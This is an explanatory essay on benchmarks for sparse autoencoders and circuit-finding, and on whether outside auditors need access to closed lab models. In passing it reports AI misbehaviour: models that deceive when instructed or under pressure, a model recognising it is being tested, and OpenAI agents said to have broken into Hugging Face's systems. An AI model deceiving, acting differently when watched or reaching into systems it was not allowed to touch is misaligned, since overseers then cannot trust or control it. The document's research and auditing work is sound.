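The poor result for plain attribution patching may be an artefact of these models. The gradients it relies on were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the models to match the programs perfectly. The circuits treated as correct may not be exact either. When the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

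InterpBench is also of little use for judging SAEs. Each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out.

### Board games and supervised dictionaries

Games offer a richer set of concepts. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on two small models, one trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games and the other in 20 million random Othello games. The researchers were independent or at universities, and three of them later co-wrote *SAEBench*. The models are given only lists of moves, but probes can read the positions of the pieces from their activations almost perfectly. Researchers therefore have a list of facts that a good SAE should capture. For chess there are 768, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on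 each of 64 squares.

The coverage score finds the best latent for each fact, such as a knight on f3, and rates it by F1. This combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the fact is true, with recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent fires on ten positions, eight of which have a knight on f3, and fails to fire on eight others that also have one. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Coverage is the best F1 that any latent reaches for each fact, averaged over all the facts. A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well all the latents with at least 95% precision for some fact together recover the whole board.

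| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs recovered much of the board, but few individual latents matched a single fact about it. Many latents are probably precise but narrow, so it takes several to cover all the positions with a knight on f3. Random models scored low, which is reassuring because automated interpretation in SAEBench gave such models nearly normal scores. Larger dictionaries also scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction than smaller ones that had looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered.

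This answer key is partial, because the rules of chess determine where the knight is but not which concepts the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track "my king" rather than "the white king". Compared with a list of facts about white and black pieces, those latents would have counted as wrong on half the moves, and good SAEs would have scored badly. The researchers therefore used only activations from just before white's turn.

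In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a supervised dictionary instead of a known right answer. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, they labelled each prompt with its two names and their order, then used the labels to compute a dictionary with directions for each name and each order. They checked that GPT-2 could still do the task using this dictionary's reconstructions, and that editing a few entries changed the model's behaviour as expected. An SAE does well if it comes close to the dictionary's results on these tests. It doesn't need to use the same concepts, because the editing test can choose different latents for every prompt.

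In the 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations*, the SAEs had interpretable latents but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues identified two faults in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts. If one of two concepts had slightly larger activations, an SAE tended to learn only that one. An SAE could also split a concept with two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents with no clear meaning. In the 2025 version, the newer Gated and TopK designs were competitive with supervised dictionaries, so the original shortfall was at least partly a weakness of the older SAEs.

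### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Researchers can know every feature an SAE should find if they generate the activations themselves instead of taking them from a language model. Earlier experiments of this kind often had fewer than ten features, and each team built its own setup. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who are also outside the big labs, built SynthSAEBench as a larger, standard version. It has 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space.

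Each feature is a random direction of length one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the directions to reduce their overlap, but the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15, where 0 means the two are at right angles and 1 means they lie on the same line.

To produce an activation, the generator first selects which features are present. It draws a number from a bell curve for each feature and switches the feature on if the number is above a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. For example, a feature with a probability of 2.5% is switched on if its number is above 1.96. Each number depends partly on 25 random values that all the features share. If two features depend on these values in similar ways, their numbers tend to be high at the same time, so the features tend to occur together.

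The generator then applies a hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be on only if its parent is on, and at most one of four siblings can be on at a time. "Dog", for instance, requires "animal" and rules out "bird". These rules would make the lower features too rare, so the generator raises their chances in the first draw. If "animal" should occur 20% of the time and "dog" 5%, "dog" needs a 25% chance in that draw, plus a little more to make up for the times a sibling replaces it.

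Finally, the generator gives each feature that is on a strength and adds up the directions:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is off) and b is a constant vector. The average strength is 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. About 34 features are on at once. The SAE receives only the sum, a, and has to recover the directions from it.

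### Matching latents to features

Suppose there are only two features, "animal" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). Whenever a dog is present, "animal" has strength 4 and "dog" has strength 3, so the activation is (4, 3). An SAE could reproduce every activation perfectly with two latents. Latent A, at (1, 0), fires for every animal except dogs. Latent B, at (0.8, 0.6), fires for dogs with a value of 5. This is a case of feature absorption, because latent A stays off for dogs even though the "animal" feature is present.

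| Overlap | Animal (1, 0) | Dog (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Latent B (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

SynthSAEBench scores the directions with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It pairs each latent with a different feature, chooses the pairing with the largest total overlap, and takes the average:

MCC = average of |w · d| over the pairs

where w is the latent's direction and d is the feature's. The best pairing here is A with "animal" and B with "dog", which gives (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. If two latents could share a feature, both would go with "animal" and the average would be 0.9, even though no latent would stand for "dog". Another score, uniqueness, counts how many different features the latents match best. Here it is 0.5, since both latents match "animal" best.

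F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with the feature it overlaps most, which is "animal" for both latents. Suppose 100 activations include 20 with an animal, eight of which are dogs. Latent A fires on the 12 other animals and latent B on the eight dogs. Neither fires when there is no animal, so both have a precision of 1, but their recall is 0.6 and 0.4. Their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57, which average 0.66. An SAE with perfect reconstruction can therefore score well below 1 on both measures. F1 can also be too low, since latent B detects dogs perfectly but is scored only as a detector of animals.

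### The best reconstruction came from one of the worst dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They used fewer latents than features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One of the five designs, Matching Pursuit, picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

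The table gives the averages Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features are active at once. Variance explained measures reconstruction, and a perfect score is 1.

| Design | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
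| ReLU | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but ranked fourth in reconstruction. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the lowest F1. Scores barely changed between training runs, so chance can't plausibly explain these large gaps.

Matryoshka's lead depends on sparsity. At an L0 of 20, it still had the highest F1, at 0.860 against 0.824 for JumpReLU, but BatchTopK had a slightly better MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's drop to latents that almost never fire. They had already changed how Matryoshka SAEs train to reduce this problem, so the standard version would have done somewhat worse.

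To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs activations so well, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and the other designs reconstructed activations less well, as expected. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its F1 and MCC fell. It seems to benefit from accidental overlaps. After it has subtracted the first few latents, it can often find another whose direction happens to fit the remainder, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. Researchers could not have run this experiment on a language model, because they cannot change how much its features overlap or check which ones are present.

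No design recovered all the features. Ordinary probes, trained with the right answers, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available. An SAE this narrow may be unable to reach a perfect MCC. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, its MCC was only about 0.87. A dictionary of 4,096 true directions would score 1, but training for reconstruction favours directions that mix in some of the features left out. Matryoshka's MCC of 0.793 is therefore closer to what this kind of training can achieve than it looks.

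### How much does a failure count?

SAEs assume that models represent concepts as directions, and SynthSAEBench makes this true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test, arguing that an SAE design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, where the assumption may be only partly true. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that cannot find circuits in tiny models will not find them in the most advanced ones.

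This reasoning is sound only if the artificial data is no harder than real activations in the ways that matter to the method. It may be harder because its features overlap more. Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, and adding features increases the overlap only slowly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SynthSAEBench has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. With 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would overlap less. Large commercial models may well have more dimensions than that, so a design that fails on SynthSAEBench because of overlap might still work on them. But real models may place related concepts close together, which would increase the overlap.

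Real activations might also have helpful structure that artificial data lacks. Lindner and colleagues raise this possibility about compiled models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy, and that some concepts may not be single directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic is that it reproduces several results from language models. Matryoshka SAEs did well in both SynthSAEBench and SAEBench despite mediocre reconstruction. SAEs also did not improve on ordinary probes in SynthSAEBench, which matches what Kantamneni and colleagues found in language models. The broad ranking of SAEs stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the feature correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. These results make the benchmark more credible,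 but the agreement with language models is partly built in, because they included hierarchy and correlation knowing that SAEs struggle with them.

The ranking also depends on how researchers train and score the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues had found in their own synthetic test that most SAE designs recovered few features. They also ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and scored each true feature by its overlap with the nearest latent. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested, came first with 0.64, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. A poor score may therefore reflect the training settings or the measure of recovery more than the design.

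Even so, SynthSAEBench weakens a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because the models don't represent concepts as directions. SAEs also did badly on the benchmark's synthetic data, where every concept is a direction, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ReLU SAEs, trained with a procedure Anthropic published in April 2024, had the lowest MCC of the five designs. This gives outsiders some reason to suspect that latents in ReLU SAEs from that period, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, mix several features, but it doesn't show which latents do.

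### A high score shows less

SAE scores on SynthSAEBench soon improved. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked with occasional suggestions to propose changes to the Matryoshka design, train the SAEs and write up the results. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, which matched the probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Another researcher's Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task with a different method, which removed any active latent that contributed too little to the reconstruction.

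One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. A normal SAE computes its latents in one pass, but the new version then adjusts them based on what the first pass failed to reconstruct. With more than three rounds of adjustment, reconstruction improved but the latents matched the true features less well. A similar thing happened with Matching Pursuit.

These gains have not clearly carried over to language models. The new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that had worked on the artificial data, and with gentler adjustments Chanin could not distinguish any improvement from noise in SAEBench's scores. Chanin has since used SynthSAEBench to audit SAEBench's scores. Testing a single change properly on a language model can cost over $1,000 in computing, whereas an SAE for SynthSAEBench takes about 20 minutes to train on one graphics card. Researchers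 can therefore try many more ideas on the artificial data, but this also makes it easier to find changes that work only on that data.

Chanin suspects that much of the improvement came from fitting this artificial dataset too closely, and plans to build others with different properties. A reader suggested a tougher check, in which a second Claude would search for realistic settings that make the new SAEs fail.

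## The view that outsiders need the lab's own model

Every benchmark described so far uses a model that anyone can download or data that researchers generated themselves. But many findings that labs announce, such as the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, concern models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Some researchers conclude that no score on another model can confirm such a finding, so outsiders need access to the lab's own model.

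### The argument for access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that what an outside auditor can learn about an AI system depends on the kind of access the auditor has.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | send inputs to the model and read its outputs |
| Grey-box | also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token |
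| White-box | read and change anything inside the model, including its weights, and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | read the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests |

They say that black-box and grey-box access do not let an auditor study a model's internal mechanisms. The boundary is less sharp, because they also say that some forms of grey-box access include activations. But an auditor who can only read activations still cannot intervene, because that requires changing them.

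Their central argument is that an auditor can show that a model has a fault by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can show that a fault is absent. Understanding the model's computation gives some evidence about inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if a classifier cannot tell from a chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of harmless conversations. It is still not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

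The argument is stronger for testing interpretability claims than for most audits. An auditor can learn a lot from a hiring system's decisions alone about whether it discriminates. But the claim that a latent represents deception is about the inside of the model, and many mechanisms could produce the same outputs. Asking the model doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

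Outsiders also have to trust the lab to report its results honestly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. When an auditor asked for a classifier's response to one input, the developer returned its response to another. A detector given only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. These classifiers were tiny, but someone reading a lab's paper is in a weaker position than this auditor, because the lab also chooses the examples.

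Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data, while another could only query the model. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. Because that team also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

The problem has become more pressing because labs now use interpretability results as evidence about safety. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes how Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic found evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8% in the model's written reasoning, but found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% when it used tools that read the model's internal states. Nobody can check the second figure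 by testing those tools on Gemma 2, because the figure depends on how well they read Mythos Preview. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have activations and, in general, whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue more broadly that auditors should be able to verify companies' claims using non-public information. They say most outside assessments use public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so outsiders who get into a lab today will still have to take some of what they see on trust.

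### The argument that open models are good enough

Developers rarely design an interpretability method for a single model. An SAE needs only activations, which every transformer has, so a general claim about SAEs should hold on Gemma 2 as well as on Claude. A method that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a hard one, as Gupta and colleagues argue for circuit-finding.

Open models also allow anyone to repeat the test, which is hard to arrange with a closed model. An evaluator inside a lab usually works under a confidentiality agreement, so readers have to trust the evaluator as well as the lab. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that replication requires lasting access to the same model, even after the company has replaced it. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights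 keeps that access.

Others argue that internals matter less than behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lists several advantages of black-box tests, including that they work whatever is inside the system and that their results faithfully reflect how it would behave in practice. Google went further in 2021, telling EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. These arguments concern how a system behaves and offer no way to check what a latent represents.

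The best evidence for the view that open models are good enough comes from cases where a method did poorly despite full access. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With full access and the most training data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, in which the model followed instructions to deceive. On other kinds of lie, they averaged 0.67. When a model lied under pressure by picking a different answer from its usual one, the detectors did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training data often made these scores worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the first kind of lie.

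An evaluator who took such a detector into a closed lab could get an impressive score and draw the wrong conclusion. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that access alone does not make evaluators' results useful. Someone first has to find out where the method fails, and open models are the practical place to do that.

### What a score on an open model can support

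The two sides mostly address different claims. One clear failure on a suitable open model refutes a general claim about a method, if the test was fair and the outsiders implemented the method properly. If the lab replies that the method works only on large models, outsiders can test that too, but only up to the size of the largest open model.

A finding about one closed model is different, because a benchmark can only show how much the lab's own evidence for it is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain latent in a closed model really tracks deception, and the lab reports that the latent passed some test. Suppose also that, on open models, the test passes 90% of latents that track their supposed concept and 30% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence should rise to

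(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If further work shows that the test passes 80% of the bad latents, the same report from the lab is worth much less:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

In SAEBench, automated interpretation gave almost normal scores to SAEs trained on a model with random weights. This weakens every claim that rests on such scores, including claims about closed models, but it doesn't show that any particular latent in a closed model is bad.

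The calculation assumes that the lab's latent is typical of those in the benchmark. But labs usually choose their published examples by hand from millions of latents, whereas AxBench samples its concepts from a long list. A few latents could be excellent even if the average score is poor, and the lab may have picked those. The calculation also assumes that pass rates are about the same on the closed model as on open ones.

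### Do scores carry over between models?

Nobody can directly measure whether scores carry over to a closed model, but researchers have tested whether they carry over from one open model to another, with mixed results.

SAEBench's two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, differ in size by a factor of more than ten. Karvonen and colleagues found that trends in reconstruction were consistent between them, but sparse probing, feature absorption, SCR and TPP, which all depend on labelled concepts, showed substantially different patterns. They think the small model represents professions, spelling and demographics too weakly for the metrics to work as intended. They therefore based their main comparison on Gemma-2-2B, which they consider closer to the models people use. By the same reasoning, the metrics might behave differently again on a model hundreds of times larger.

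Scores carried over better between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same drawbacks of wide dictionaries in Google DeepMind's SAEs for both models. Unlearning also failed almost completely at the last layer they tested in each model. This is better evidence that the harm from wide dictionaries is general, but the two models are from the same family, and the same lab trained both sets of SAEs.

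AxBench used the instruction-following versions of the same two models. The table shows the steering scores that Wu and colleagues reported, averaged over two layers in each model. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that learns to edit activations without changing the weights.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
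| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model, but prompting scored almost 40% higher on the larger one. ReFT-r1 scored 80% as high as prompting on the smaller model and less than half as high on the larger. Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have concluded that fine-tuning and prompting steer about equally well, which was not true of a model only four or five times as large.

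The SAE's score hardly changed, so the finding that labelled latents steer badly held in both models. Prompting presumably improved because larger models follow instructions better. If so, the gap between prompting and the SAE may be even wider in the largest commercial models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The comparison is also imperfect because the concepts differed between the models, and the smaller model's SAEs were trained on its base version, before instruction training, which may have lowered their score.

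When latents were chosen by label, the SAE's average AUROC for detection fell from 0.75 on the smaller model to 0.65 on the larger one, but it stayed at about 0.92 when they were chosen using training examples. The steering scores don't show this change. The larger model's SAE therefore had latents that detected the concepts well, but the labels were a worse guide to them. If labels tend to get less reliable as models grow, lists of labelled latents from very large models need especially careful reading.

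Google DeepMind had released SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but no labels for their latents were public, so AxBench could not test models larger than nine billion parameters.

Models can also differ for reasons other than size. In the lie-detection experiment, a detector that read only the text of the replies had an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, although both have about 25 billion parameters. Full access to the internals added 0.21 on Mistral's model and 0.08 on Google's. On the other models, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, but on Mistral's the detector kept improving with deeper layers. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement set by testing one model may be wrong for another.

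### Testing the lab's method or a copy of it

Outsiders often have to rebuild a lab's method from its description, so a bad score may reflect their copy rather than the method. In SAEBench, for example, the result for ReLU SAEs, the design Anthropic used, changed with the training recipe. For the trial version, Karvonen and colleagues used the recipe from Anthropic's 2023 paper, and the ReLU SAEs had low levels of feature absorption. For the full version, they switched to the recipe Anthropic published in April 2024, and the ReLU SAEs had more absorption than any other design.

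After inspecting the SAEs, the researchers blamed the first result on dead latents, which never fire. Their explanation is plausible, because an SAE with many dead latents is effectively a smaller dictionary, and those usually show less absorption. The new recipe may not explain the whole reversal, though, because the full version also uses a looser definition of absorption.

The change of recipe would have been easy to miss, because both recipes came from Anthropic and both produce what researchers call a ReLU SAE. Smaller details can also affect the outcome. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that the decoder's starting values were important for avoiding dead latents.

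It is unclear which result better predicts absorption in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The timing suggests high absorption, since Anthropic announced them a month after publishing the newer recipe. But most latents in the largest SAE never fired in Anthropic's sample, and dead latents made absorption look low in the trial version. Only someone with access to Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs could measure the absorption directly.

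When outsiders reimplement a lab's method, the lab can answer any poor score by saying that they built it badly, and sometimes it will be right. Here the error happened to favour the lab's design, and the researchers could correct it only because Anthropic had published the better recipe. Outsiders can avoid this problem by testing SAEs that the lab trained and released, as Chaudhary and Geiger did with OpenAI's SAE for GPT-2 small.

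### Released weights and hosted access

Outsiders can check a finding about a model if the lab releases the model's weights and the SAEs trained on it. Google DeepMind did this with Gemma Scope, which researchers have often used to test interpretability claims, including in AxBench and MIB. Outsiders can also use open-weight models to study methods that a lab uses on closed ones. According to gentic.news (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute used the open-weight model GLM-5 to examine a steering technique from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the weights of the models behind their best-known interpretability findings.

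Hosted access lets outsiders experiment on a model's internals without having their own copy. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system in which a researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs it on shared computers that already hold the model. NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so researchers can study models they could not afford to run themselves.

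NDIF hosts only open models. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose that closed labs host their own models in the same way. The lab would keep its weights private, monitor what researchers do and limit how much data they can download. Bau directs NDIF, so he has an interest in the proposal, but he and his colleagues give a good example of how closed models limit research. They considered OpenAI's reasoning models the best available in March 2025, yet interpretability research on reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek-R1 because researchers could examine its internals.

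The main objection to hosted access is that it might leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues point out that even if the weights stay on the lab's computers, someone might be able to reconstruct them from some internal quantities, such as products of weights and activations. They describe one possible safeguard, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them for the lab to run on the real one. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining hardware that keeps computations confidential with a standard interface for analysis and controls on what information can leave. It also says that companies will not grant access to internals while their trade secrets are at risk. No closed lab appears to have opened a leading model to outsiders in this way, so nobody has used hosted access to test an interpretability claim about one.

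### Evaluators inside the lab

A lab can also invite outsiders in. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. AI evaluators have had much less authority than these inspectors.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading this text can reveal a lot about a model but cannot verify a claim about its activations.

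Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms could not have checked an interpretability finding, even if it helped explain the incident.

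In September, six companies signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that such work still had no uniform set of rules. The same month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators inside a company should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. That approach would suit interpretability findings, since evaluators could test whether a named latent does what the company says it does.

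On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. One of the claims is that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable, but none of the four is about interpretability.

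Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, comes closest to what Casper and colleagues asked for. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the announcement promises "deep access" without defining it. The stated aims are to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, not to check OpenAI's published findings. Goodfire will also use its own platform, so readers would need some reason to trust that platform's results, which a record on open models could provide.

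### What regulators can demand

Regulators could make access less dependent on a lab's goodwill, but the existing rules are vague about internals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign, requires them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't say what this means in practice. It mentions three standards, and they propose a level of access for each:

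| Standard in the code | Proposed access to the model |
|---|---|
| Best practice | black-box |
| State of the art | grey-box |
| More innovative | white-box |

On this reading, a company could follow best practice without showing outsiders any activations. Apollo Research wants a stricter interpretation, in which the state of the art would include activations whenever a model might be hiding its capabilities or might recognise a test. It points out that the code already lists activations among what a company's own evaluators should have, where appropriate.

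The European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026. In principle, it could use this power to check a lab's claims about the inside of a model, but it does not appear to have done so. It would need specialists to run the experiments and methods that had already proved reliable on models where others could check the results.

American rules offer less. California's law requires companies to report certain serious safety incidents, but it defines them so narrowly that, according to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. An inaccurate claim about a latent would be even further from qualifying.

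## Whether the scores are reliable and measure what they should

Even with full access to a lab's model, outsiders would need a trustworthy way to score what they found, so several researchers have tested the benchmarks. To be useful, a score needs to come out about the same when someone repeats the test, and it also needs to be higher for an SAE that describes the model better. A benchmark that gave every SAE the same score would meet the first requirement but not the second.

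The most thorough check is Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench and helped build SynthSAEBench, which the audit uses as ground truth. The audit covers sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation and RAVEL, and includes reconstruction for comparison. Chanin left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and feature absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault.

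### Repeating a test on the same SAE

Many of the metrics depend on random choices, such as which latents to describe. A seed is a number that fixes those choices. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a different seed each time. Any change in the score was therefore noise. In the table, variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

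| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
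| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP did worst, with 36% variation at 20 deletions, the number used for SAEBench's main results. One SAE would have to score more than twice as high as another for a single run of each to distinguish them.

RAVEL's overall score, the average of Cause and Iso, barely changed between runs, although Cause varied by 2.8% and Iso by 2.5%. The two must therefore have moved in opposite directions. The seed apparently affects the trained mask's balance between changing the target fact and preserving the others, so interpreting Cause and Iso separately requires several runs.

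Chanin also compared average scores for a second Gemma Scope SAE with the ones SAEBench had published. Eight of the nine agreed to within 0.012, and the exception was SCR with 500 deletions. Outsiders can evidently reproduce SAEBench's scores, though this doesn't show whether the scores measure what they should.

### How large a difference counts

Suppose two SAEs score 0.74 and 0.76 on sparse probing with one latent. If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ√2. With σ known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, to pass the usual 5% test. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate σ, so the multiplier has to be larger. If s is the estimate,

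minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For this metric, s is 0.009, which gives 0.035. The 0.02 gap between the two SAEs could therefore easily be luck, but a gap of 0.05 probably would not be.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold a gap must clear. Chanin's general formula puts the threshold at about 2.3s with three runs each and 1.5s with five, or 0.020 and 0.013 here. The audit gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula. Under the formula, the gap of 0.02 would be borderline with three runs and pass with five.

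These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. On a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation for one-latent probing was 0.004 instead of 0.009. For SCR with 500 deletions, it ranged from 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small.

### Scores that fell as training went on

Chanin next trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. There was one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at each of two sparsity levels. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's overall score improved with training.

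During training, TPP improved in all four SAEs when the test deleted ten latents or fewer, but got worse in all four when it deleted 50 or more. SCR with ten deletions got worse in both BatchTopK SAEs. A developer who relied on that SCR score would have concluded that training was harming the SAE.

Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric, but training could make an SAE worse in some respects. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that more data increased absorption. A concept might also split across more latents as training goes on, so that deleting a fixed number removes less of it. Splitting doesn't fit the TPP results, though, because it should lower scores most when the test deletes only a few latents, and TPP scores fell when it deleted many.

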